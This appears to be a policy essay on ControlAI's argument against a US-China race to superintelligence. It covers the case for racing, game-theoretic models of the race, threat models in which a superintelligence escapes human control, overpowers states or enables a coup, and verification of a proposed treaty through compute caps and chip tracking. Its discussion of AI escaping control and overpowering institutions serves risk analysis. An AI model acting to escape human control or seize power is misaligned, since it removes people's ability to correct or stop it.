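# ControlAI's case against a US-China race to superintelligence

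## ControlAI and the argument for racing China

ControlAI is a London-based non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Andrea Miotti is its founder and chief executive. Most of its work is persuasion, and according to its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its campaign blueprint, calls on each country to outlaw the deliberate development of superintelligence and some of the steps towards it, such as building AI systems that do AI research or break into computers. Companies would have to show that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities before they run it, and they would need a licence for advanced work. National laws would come first, followed by a treaty once enough countries have acted.

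ControlAI argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat the purposes of both the United States and China, and that a ban with inspections would leave both safer. It is answering the obvious objection that if the United States holds back, China will build superintelligence anyway, and Americans will have given up the most powerful technology in history to a rival.

### What the words mean

People on both sides don't all mean the same thing by "superintelligence" (or ASI, for artificial superintelligence). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". ControlAI's blueprint sets a higher threshold, describing systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined and able to outsmart and outcompete the species as a whole. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, adds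 that they would be fully autonomous and able to overpower national security institutions.

An AI that acts on its own and can overpower any state's security forces is more or less by definition beyond government control, so a reader who accepts ControlAI's wording has already accepted a good part of its conclusion. People who want to beat China to superintelligence usually picture an equally intelligent system that does what it is told.

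Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower every other actor in the world. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the main work of building better AI systems, so that a lead can help its holder get further ahead. Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run AI. ControlAI uses its own term, "ASI precursors", for the tools, techniques and resources critical to building superintelligence, including compute and today's AI systems.

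### The case for going faster

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that he often hears a short version of the argument from people who work on AI. They say America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. People who reason this way accept that the technology is dangerous but think the choice to slow down isn't theirs.

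The full argument for racing needs more than that:

1. Superintelligence is possible, and it may arrive within a few years.
2. The first country to have it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. China will not stop trying to build it.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse for the world than an American one.
5. So the United States must go faster.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to holding all five. He writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the free world's "very survival" will be at stake in the race.

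ControlAI and the advocates of racing largely agree on timing. Aschenbrenner called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote of a possible "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027. ControlAI says superintelligence could arrive before 2030. A different camp rejects the first premise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), which has Miotti among its four authors, calls this camp's view the "replacement doctrine". Its members expect AI to take over a large share of human work without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation. If they are right, there is no finish line, and the rest of the argument for racing fails.

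American chip policy depends on the same question. Jake Sullivan, a former National Security Adviser, called a decision to loosen export controls on advanced chips "nuts", because it gave away the American advantage. But Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that many such decisions depend on whether one expects AI to accelerate towards superintelligence or to plateau. The title of a Brookings piece makes a conditional case for loosening the controls: *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls*.

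The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is based on how automating AI research would change its pace. Today that pace depends on how fast human experts can work. Once AI systems do most of the research, that limit disappears. Shortages of compute or energy may still slow progress, but AI can work on those too, for instance by designing faster chips. Amadori and colleagues explain that the pace of progress then depends on the quality of the best AI available to each country, so the country with the best AI improves fastest. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

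The next step in the argument is military. Aschenbrenner and researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, say such AI might produce new weapons of mass destruction, swarms of autonomous drones, and cyberattacks strong enough to disable a country's means of retaliation. The most consequential advances would be those that undermine nuclear deterrence. Better sensors and targeting could greatly improve missile defence, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. A country that can shoot down or disable its rival's nuclear forces no longer has to fear them. Hendrycks and co-authors compare this advantage to the Conquistadors' superiority over the Aztecs.

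Defenders of the claim that a lead can only grow tend to talk only about speed, but the claim also depends on secrecy. Suppose AI ability doubles every six months in two countries, and one of them is six months ahead. The leader goes from 2 to 4 to 8 while the other goes from 1 to 2 to 4. The gap in ability widens, but the laggard stays six months behind. For the delay to grow, better AI has to shorten its own doubling time, and the laggard has to be unable to copy. Copying is common at present. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership*, a 2026 paper in favour of keeping ahead of China, attributes the Chinese labs' closeness to loopholes in US export controls and to large-scale "distillation", in which a lab trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. Theft might get harder later. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, ControlAI's own study of the race, expects governments to protect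 their programmes with state-level security.

ControlAI concedes much to advocates of racing on whether China will stop. Its essay *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, online by 30 April 2026, points out that Alibaba, one of China's largest internet companies, explicitly aims to build superintelligence. The essay concludes that a plan that leaves adversaries free to build superintelligence cannot prevent it.

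More recent evidence is mixed. On 20 November 2026, a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Four days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, had published a warning that AI could, in an "intelligence explosion", develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), who collects both items in *Trump on superintelligence*, cautions that China's own record of the meeting is short and that the Qiushi article does not call for slowing down. The Chinese AI company Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If so, people who say "China will not stop" are describing a country that has not refused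 to stop, because it has hardly considered the question.

The fourth premise is about who wins. Anthropic's case rests on the Chinese Communist Party's existing use of AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack governments and companies abroad, and strengthen the army. Hendrycks and co-authors fear that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian regime unshakable. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese domination of the world the greatest risk of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which reports both, notes that the people making this argument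 also benefit from it. That is a reason to check their claims, though it doesn't make them false.

Amodei repeated in 2026 that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with him that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the larger claim "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last, and why model quality should decide the matter when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also count. These questions cast some doubt on the weaker versions of the argument, in which AI is one source of power among several. They cast less doubt on Aschenbrenner's version, since he thinks superintelligence would overwhelm the other sources. In response to that version, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that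 the United States would still control superintelligence.

The conclusion that America must speed up has had official backing since November 2024. That month, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people do. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries. In practice, the administration has wavered. It blocked sales of one Nvidia chip, the H20, to China in April 2025 and reversed course in July, though as of June 2026 its stated policy was still to keep the most advanced chips from China.

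In the US, the same reasoning is an argument for building data centres. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*, from spring 2026, contrasts the jobs at new American data centres with China's power supply. By its figures, China added generating capacity in 2025 equal to 40% of the US grid.

Aschenbrenner's argument for racing China ends in a deal rather than conquest. Once it is clear that the US will win, he would have it offer to stay out of Chinese affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept a regime that stops superintelligence from spreading. This is the best version of the racing argument because, like ControlAI's proposal, it ends in an agreement. Aschenbrenner and ControlAI then disagree largely about whether to negotiate before the race or near its end, when US victory is clear.

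Even so, the fifth line doesn't quite follow from the other four. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an academic paper against the race, distinguishes two aims that the slogan combines. A country can seek a general technological lead over China, in chips, industry and ordinary AI, without racing to superintelligence.

The list is also missing the premise that whoever builds superintelligence will be technically able to keep it under control. Amadori and colleagues identify this belief as central to the racers' view, which they call the "dominance doctrine". Without it, the second premise fails because the advantage goes to the AI rather than to any country. The fourth fails as well, since it no longer matters much whose laboratory built the system. ControlAI accepts the racers' timetable and most of their account of how a lead compounds, but disagrees with them about whether the builder could control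 the system.

### ControlAI's texts on the race

ControlAI worked out this position over about two years:

- October 2024: in *A Narrow Path*, its staff proposed a three-phase plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, which countries would coordinate on instead of having one power impose it.
- September 2025: Amadori and colleagues traced the split between those who hope to win the race and those who expect extinction to the single question of control.
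- By early November 2025: the authors of *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* asked where a race leads if nobody coordinates, and found three endings (war, domination by one power, or loss of control).
- Late 2025: in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, they proposed that countries too small to race form a coalition and press the superpowers to stop.
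- November 2025: Miotti (2025), in *The AI Ban We Need*, offered the repair of the ozone layer as a precedent for fast collective action.
- By 30 April 2026: the data-centre essay opposed a purely domestic ban on new data centres, calling it "unilateral disarmament".
- June 2026: Miotti's treaty essay in the magazine Persuasion recast the ban as national security policy, a "doctrine of superintelligence prevention" for the United States.
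- August 2026: Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, took up a report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its AIs were too dangerous.
- September 2026: Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

The data-centre essay is hard to reconcile with the earlier blueprint. The essay's objection is that a country which restricts a precursor on its own gives something up while its rivals carry on. Yet *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks individual countries to ban other precursors, including automated AI research, immediately and before any treaty exists. An American ban on automated AI research seems open to the same objection, perhaps more so, because the racing argument depends so much on who automates research first. ControlAI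 can more easily defend one country acting first to ban superintelligence itself. Miotti thinks no country has an interest in anyone building superintelligence, even itself, so a country that renounces it loses nothing it could have used.

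## Why ControlAI says no country can win the race

Miotti claims that no country has an interest in superintelligence, even its own. This claim depends on a forecast of how a race would end, which Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens make in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They assume that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI, and focus on the case where progress is fast and AI systems do most AI research.

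### Three ways for a race to end

In that case, ControlAI shares the racers' view that the country with the best AI keeps pulling ahead. Both superpowers understand this, so each tries to be first to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The one that is behind also knows that waiting worsens its position.

ControlAI sees three likely endings to the race. One superpower may reach superintelligence, keep control of it and dominate the world permanently. The leading country may lose control of its AI, which then kills everyone or leaves people permanently without power. Or a trailing country may attack first to wreck the leader's AI programme, starting a war between major powers.

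The trailing country is more likely to attack if it can predict when its missiles will stop deterring anyone. China's leaders could estimate that date if their intelligence services know how capable the best American systems are, or if progress is steady enough to extrapolate. They would then know they had one last chance to act before it. If progress is erratic, or the United States hides its programme well, they may not realise this in time. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly warns that growing confidence about who will win could push the expected loser towards extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones.

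In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman doubt that the leading country could hide its progress, because rivals can watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. They note that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. They think a country could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't grasp what superintelligence means, couldn't see how close it was, or thought they could still win. But if the rivals don't grasp it, there is no need to race them, and if they think they can win, the race is too close to leave time for safety. China could keep up by stealing American research, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal it. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

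Smaller countries have little influence over the race. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding parts of the chip supply chain, but ControlAI expects the superpowers to build their own within a few years. That leaves what ControlAI calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it finishes first, avoids a war and keeps control of its AI. Even then, nothing would oblige the superpower to respect its ally's independence.

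ControlAI is less definite about what happens if AI progress stalls before AI can decide a war between superpowers or escape human control. It gives no detailed forecast but lists some dangers. Weaker AI might still produce weapons that break mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. Mass unemployment could concentrate power. AI could also produce persuasive propaganda tailored to small groups, and democracies would be especially vulnerable to it. Middle powers would lose influence if foreign companies automated their economies. These worries are real, but they don't show that no country can win. If AI levels off, a country can still come out ahead in the ordinary way, with stronger industry and a stronger army.

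### How much depends on losing control

War and loss of control are disasters for everyone, but a superpower that ends up dominating the world has won, at least on its own terms. The claim that no country can win therefore holds only if war or loss of control is very likely.

The claim that no country can win depends more on the risk of losing control of superintelligence than on the risk of war, as some made-up numbers (not ControlAI's) show. Suppose a race has a 10% chance of ending in war, and if it doesn't, whoever finishes first has a 50% chance of losing control. Then it matters who finishes first in only 45% of cases (0.9 × 0.5). If the chance of losing control is 5% instead, it matters in about 86% (0.9 × 0.95), and the chance of war would have to rise to about 53% to bring that back down to 45%. So someone who thinks superintelligence is controllable can accept the rest of the model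 and still care a great deal about beating China.

Leahy and Alfour, writing for ControlAI, state flatly that superintelligence is uncontrollable. Other critics of the race are more cautious. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the odds and describe experts as divided. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. If the chance of war is again 10%, then in about 77% of cases it matters who wins.

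A survey average may understate the risk in a race, though. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI can overwhelm every rival military only if it improves extremely fast, which is also when it is hardest to control. Control methods that work on one system may fail on a far more capable successor, with little time to invent new ones. Competition adds to the risk. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. This is good evidence that a race makes losing control more likely, but not that it makes it certain.

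Katzke and Futerman give another reason to doubt that domination is a victory, which applies even if control works perfectly. An AI that can defeat any foreign army can also defeat its own country's army, courts and police. The few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a government agency, could stage a coup. A shorter version of the argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), raises the question of how Congress could oversee an agency with that much power. This is a problem for anyone who wants to race in order to save democracy, but much less of one for a government that only wants to remain the dominant power.

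### Whether both countries would rather stop

Even a very dangerous race may be unavoidable if each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will race.

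They illustrate this with scores. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back (10 rather than 2), and by racing if it expects the other to race (1 rather than 0). If a country that raced alone got 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

With Katzke and Futerman's scores, a country should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification can be far from perfect. But the threshold is low because of the scores they chose. If they had scored racing alone at 9, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but a country would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

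Katzke and Futerman also describe a case where racing is rational. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad, it builds, because 10% is less than 20%. If the chance of losing control were 50%, it would wait unless it thought China was more than 50% likely to build. So the higher the chance of losing control, the less two rivals have to trust each other in order to wait.

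Roussel and colleagues put a number on how bad losing control has to look. In their model, pausing removes the risk of catastrophe but makes a country slower. A safe win scores 1, and in a winner-takes-all race a safe loss scores 0. Catastrophe scores −C. For two evenly matched countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas work out as follows:

| How bad catastrophe looks (C) | What the two countries do |
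|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses even if the other races |

The gap between defeat and catastrophe has to be at least 1.6 times as large as the gap between victory and defeat. A government that thinks extinction is no worse than Chinese domination has a C of 0, so it races. A country that is far behind needs a C of up to about 4 before it will agree to stop, because a pause locks in its defeat.

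Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and we can infer little from it about opinion in Beijing. They concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from the more pessimistic game, a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, is also named after that game, although Roussel and colleagues describe its model as a bridge between the two games. The model includes what countries earn from AI during the race, which Katzke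 and Futerman's table of scores leaves out.

If the trust dilemma is the right model, what each country believes about the other matters a great deal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint meant to beat China could cause China to start racing.

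### Whether a race could be stable

ControlAI expects visible progress to invite attack. Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite in the RAND collection she wrote with colleagues. In her view, the danger lies in the long period before human-level AI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. The early nuclear age was like this, with repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development, if visible enough for rivals to follow, would shorten that period. The resulting AI could help governments simulate a crisis and see how the other side might interpret a threat.

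The two views can both be right because they assume a rival would see different things. A clear view is reassuring if neither country is close to overpowering the other, but if one is close, the other will see that it must act now. Kreps treats advanced AI mainly as a forecasting tool, expects it in 15 to 30 years and assumes moderate openness. Brundage, in the same collection, expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. That would leave little time for Kreps's shared simulations, and Kreps admits that a country hoping for an edge might prefer secrecy.

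James Fearon, in the same RAND collection, disputes a different part of the model. He argues that even very advanced AI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability, because nobody can rehearse a perfect first strike in the real world, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises the same doubt and adds that a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to respond. If Fearon is right, finishing first doesn't bring world domination, and the loser has no good reason to attack.

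A government may attack anyway. Karl Mueller, also writing for RAND, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe that they would win a war. If Fearon is right, domination is less likely, but war is less likely only if the governments concerned also accept his argument.

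Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one country rushes to gain dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, at first perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run and in the extreme by bombing data centres. They argue that because sabotage is relatively easy, no country can expect to succeed, and that the superpowers are already in this position.

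This is close to ControlAI's war scenario, except that the leader backs down in time. To do so, the leader has to know roughly where its rival's red line is and believe that the rival will act. ControlAI doubts that nuclear-armed middle powers could deter a leader this way, because their red lines would be unclear and their only threat would be all-or-nothing. The objection has less force against MAIM, because a saboteur can start small. But each side would still have to judge whether a rival's project had become dangerous, and a mistake in either direction could be catastrophic.

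*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become resilient enough to withstand a rival's AI-enabled attacks, as an alternative to racing or slowing down. If that worked, coming second would no longer be fatal, and a trailing country would have less reason to strike. The strategy probably wouldn't work against the kind of superintelligence that ControlAI describes.

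### American companies and American security

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argue in ControlAI's essay on data centres that the leading AI companies, which advocates of racing tend to treat as America's team, hand strategic assets to China when left unregulated. The companies publish key techniques, release software openly and give the public access to strong systems, which Chinese developers have used to train near-copies. Leahy and Alfour observe that nobody would let Lockheed Martin publish critical details of the F-35. The AI companies also don't require security clearances or follow the security rules that bind American arms makers. Their employees can leave for Chinese firms, as some from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have done.

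Leahy and Alfour's evidence is uneven. Outsiders did gain access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, but the essay offers only a rumour that the model reached China. Two of the departures it names led to new companies in Israel and France rather than China. Leahy and Alfour also treat openness only as a loss, whereas Kreps welcomes openly released models because they help rivals see how they compare.

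The argument works well against deregulation but less well against a secret government project with military security, which is what ControlAI expects a race to become. It also fits awkwardly with ControlAI's model. If American research keeps leaking, China stays close behind, which makes domination less likely and a desperate attack less tempting. But such a close race still gives both countries strong reasons to skimp on safety.

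Leahy and Alfour then distinguish superintelligence from its precursors. They say a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because an uncontrollable system that could stage a coup threatens its own government first. But armies, scientists and programmers already use precursors. AI has played a part on the battlefield in Ukraine and in the US conflict with Iran, and the AI system AlphaFold has led to breakthroughs in biology. For one country to give up precursors alone would be the "unilateral disarmament" the essay warns against, so ControlAI wants restrictions on them to begin only once enough countries have joined.

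Leahy and Alfour add that an American ban on new data centres wouldn't stop superintelligence, because companies could build abroad or put their money into better algorithms. Training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have originally cost about $43,000. Training an equal model now costs about $73, more than 500 times less. With gains like that, they write, existing data centres might eventually be able to run superintelligence.

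That last point is a problem for Leahy and Alfour's own distinction. If a company can reach superintelligence by improving the algorithms in a data centre it already owns, it needs only things that they don't want a country to give up unilaterally. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about telling the two apart, since they expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centres. But they concede that this could change if algorithms became much more efficient.

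The distinction between superintelligence and its precursors helps a country say what it wants to avoid, but it is harder to write into law. ControlAI defines superintelligence by its power to outcompete humanity, and a regulator can't safely wait to observe that power before acting. A country that bans only superintelligence therefore has to stop its companies before they reach it. The earlier it stops them, the more of the precursors' military and economic value it gives up while its rivals continue.

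## The international ban ControlAI proposes and how it would be checked

A country that restrains its own companies loses ground only if its rivals carry on, so ControlAI wants all countries to stop together. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) suggested a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. *A Narrow Path* (2024) keeps limits on computing power but adds rules about what AI systems may do, and institutions to enforce them.

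### A Narrow Path

In Phase 0 of the plan, called Safety, countries immediately pass laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The rules are close to those of *The Direct Institutional Plan*. Companies could not use AI to improve other AI, nor could they build AI able to break out of its computers. The largest models would need a licence. National regulators could halt training runs, prosecute offenders and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

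A rule against AI improving AI could easily outlaw ordinary programming tools. ControlAI therefore limits it to "found systems", which a computer finds by mathematical optimisation, rather than programs people write. This excludes most software but still covers ChatGPT and practically every other leading AI, because companies train them by optimisation. The rule would also disrupt AI companies more now than in 2024, because they employ many programmers, and by spring 2026 ControlAI itself was reporting that programmers use AI for most software development tasks.

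Miotti explained the 20-year figure in an October 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He called the number a "forcing function" because it makes planners ask whether their measures would hold that long, instead of whether they would help a little. He also thinks governments need roughly that long to build new institutions and develop a science for predicting what an AI will be able to do.

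Phase 1, Stability, deals with rivalry between countries. Miotti expects that a country that limits its own AI and then sees others rushing ahead will question those limits, and that national laws will gradually weaken. So he wants an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to track the world's compute and check that each country enforces the rules. Countries would also monitor each other and impose sanctions on those that break the rules.

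Members would also benefit from the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), a joint laboratory where countries would do AI research too risky for private companies, under military-grade security. GUARD would share whatever it had proved safe with the countries that signed. Miotti hopes governments would pursue their ambitions there instead of in secret national projects. His interviewer asked whether a country like Nigeria would receive the benefits, since many discoveries could also help someone make a weapon. Miotti replied that GUARD might release some results only to member governments. That seems reasonable, but the most valuable discoveries would then be the hardest to share, which makes GUARD a weaker reason to join. Phase 2, Flourishing, would use the new science to build powerful AI that people can control.

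ControlAI would also limit the computing power of each data centre to create what nuclear inspectors call breakout time, the delay between deciding to cheat and succeeding. For example, ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), sent to the US government, would require licences for data centres that can do more than 10¹⁷ operations a second and for training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations in total. A data centre just small enough to avoid a licence would have to run at full capacity for 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to do a training run that size.

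### When the limits would begin

In those comments, from March 2025, ControlAI asked the United States to license training and data centres at home and then lead other countries into a deal. A year later, it wanted countries to limit compute and existing AI systems through agreements that become binding only once a critical mass of countries has joined.

The order has therefore changed for precursors, though ControlAI doesn't say so. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2026 essay argues mainly against banning precursors and never withdraws the licensing scheme. The change also began before 2026, since the middle-powers agreement of late 2025 already has a threshold for taking effect. For superintelligence itself, ControlAI still wants every country to pass a ban without waiting for the others.

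A conditional agreement is easy to sign because a country gives up nothing until enough others have signed. The drawback is that no restrictions apply in the meantime, and ControlAI thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

### Counting chips and data centres

Miotti argues that a ban could be verified because few companies can make the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips. Large data centres use as much power as small cities, and satellites can see them. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

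Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden AI. For ways to check this, ControlAI's middle-powers paper points to a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have governments look for existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence services, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Governments would then track new chips from the factory and check how their owners use them.

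MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². The ban would prevent anyone from training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, though people could go on using existing models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets the monitoring threshold for chip clusters at the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would do 10²² operations in about 18 days but would need five years for 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the approval rule but could not quickly break the ban.

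The narrow supply chain helps less with China. Huawei designs AI chips that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes without ASML's most advanced machines. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is few by Nvidia's standards, and production has presumably grown since. But if each chip does 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand of them, half a percent of that output, could finish a 10²⁴-operation training run in under six weeks.

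So refusing to sell chips to China wouldn't stop it from breaking MIRI's limits. Inspectors might still be able to count China's chips, because its advanced chip factories are also large and few, but they would need Beijing's permission to enter. Miotti's supply-chain argument is good evidence that countries could verify a treaty China had agreed to, but much weaker evidence that they could impose one.

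Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Miotti warns that within a few years superintelligence might take so little hardware that monitoring becomes impossible. In ControlAI's own example, the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell more than 500-fold in roughly seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. If costs kept falling at that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $100,000 in ten years and $11 in 20. GPT-2 is a small, old model and the trend may not carry over to larger ones, so the $11 figure is only an illustration. But if anything like this trend continues, a fixed limit on computing can't stay effective for 20 years.

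Both groups anticipate this problem. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms, have inspectors interview researchers, and let governments change the thresholds later. They think their agreement would work technically if it began now, but concede that advances in AI could undermine it. Research is also much harder to monitor than a data centre. As a fail-safe, *A Narrow Path* would compare AI systems with human remote workers and treat any AI that does better as if it had crossed the compute limit. That would catch an unexpectedly efficient AI, but only after somebody had built it and let a regulator test it.

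Miotti also hopes for chips that can report how much computing a training run uses and whether its owner has a licence. He thinks these would show inspectors more than they can see of nuclear programmes. But China's own chips would need this feature as well as Nvidia's.

### Enforcing the rules inside China

A participant in a policy sprint at Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, red-teamed *A Narrow Path*, focusing on China, and found four ways it could fail.

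- *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". Chinese regulators can't count on that when the Party or a powerful company wants something else.
- Local officials might protect AI companies that bring growth and prestige. During an anti-pollution campaign that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off air monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors.
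- A company could train several models that are each below the compute limit and then merge them into a stronger one.
- The government itself might leave the treaty once China can make enough good chips and no longer fears losing foreign ones.

The red-teamer thinks the plan can be fixed, and suggests copying how China's civil nuclear industry is overseen, where IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the Party but are competent and have outside supervision. The red-teamer also suggests giving China its rewards early, such as access to advanced chips and a prominent role in GUARD.

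This deals fairly well with the first three problems, which come from people disobeying Beijing. It does less about Beijing changing its mind. An American government could also change its mind, and the red-teamer concedes that the US may currently be the larger obstacle to a treaty. MIRI's draft takes more account of this. Scher and colleagues make the US and China the founding members of the council that runs the agreement, and allow each to check the other with its own intelligence services. They admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and that inspections might leak secrets.

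### An agreement among middle powers

MIRI assumes the superpowers will lead, while ControlAI's middle-powers paper describes how other countries could start without them and press them to join. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. ControlAI thinks countries could reach this threshold without a superpower, and that a group this large could put pressure on one.

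Members would then stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the verification framework, and stop buying AI services from them. They would agree in advance on heavier penalties for each further step towards superintelligence, from targeted sanctions to a general embargo and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act at once, so that a superpower couldn't retaliate against just one of them. In extreme cases they would treat the development of dangerous AI as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

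ControlAI hopes each new member would give other countries more reason to join, since staying out would leave them worse off. Eventually either superpower could badly damage the other by joining, because the one left outside would face the rest of the world alone.

The population threshold is harder to reach than the GDP threshold. Here is a coalition of rich countries, in rounded 2025 figures, when world GDP was about $117 trillion and world population about 8.2 billion:

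| Member | GDP ($ trillion) | Population (million) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 21.1 | 450 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 123 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 69 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 41 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 52 |
| **Total** | **33.6** | **735** |
| **Share of world** | **29%** | **9%** |

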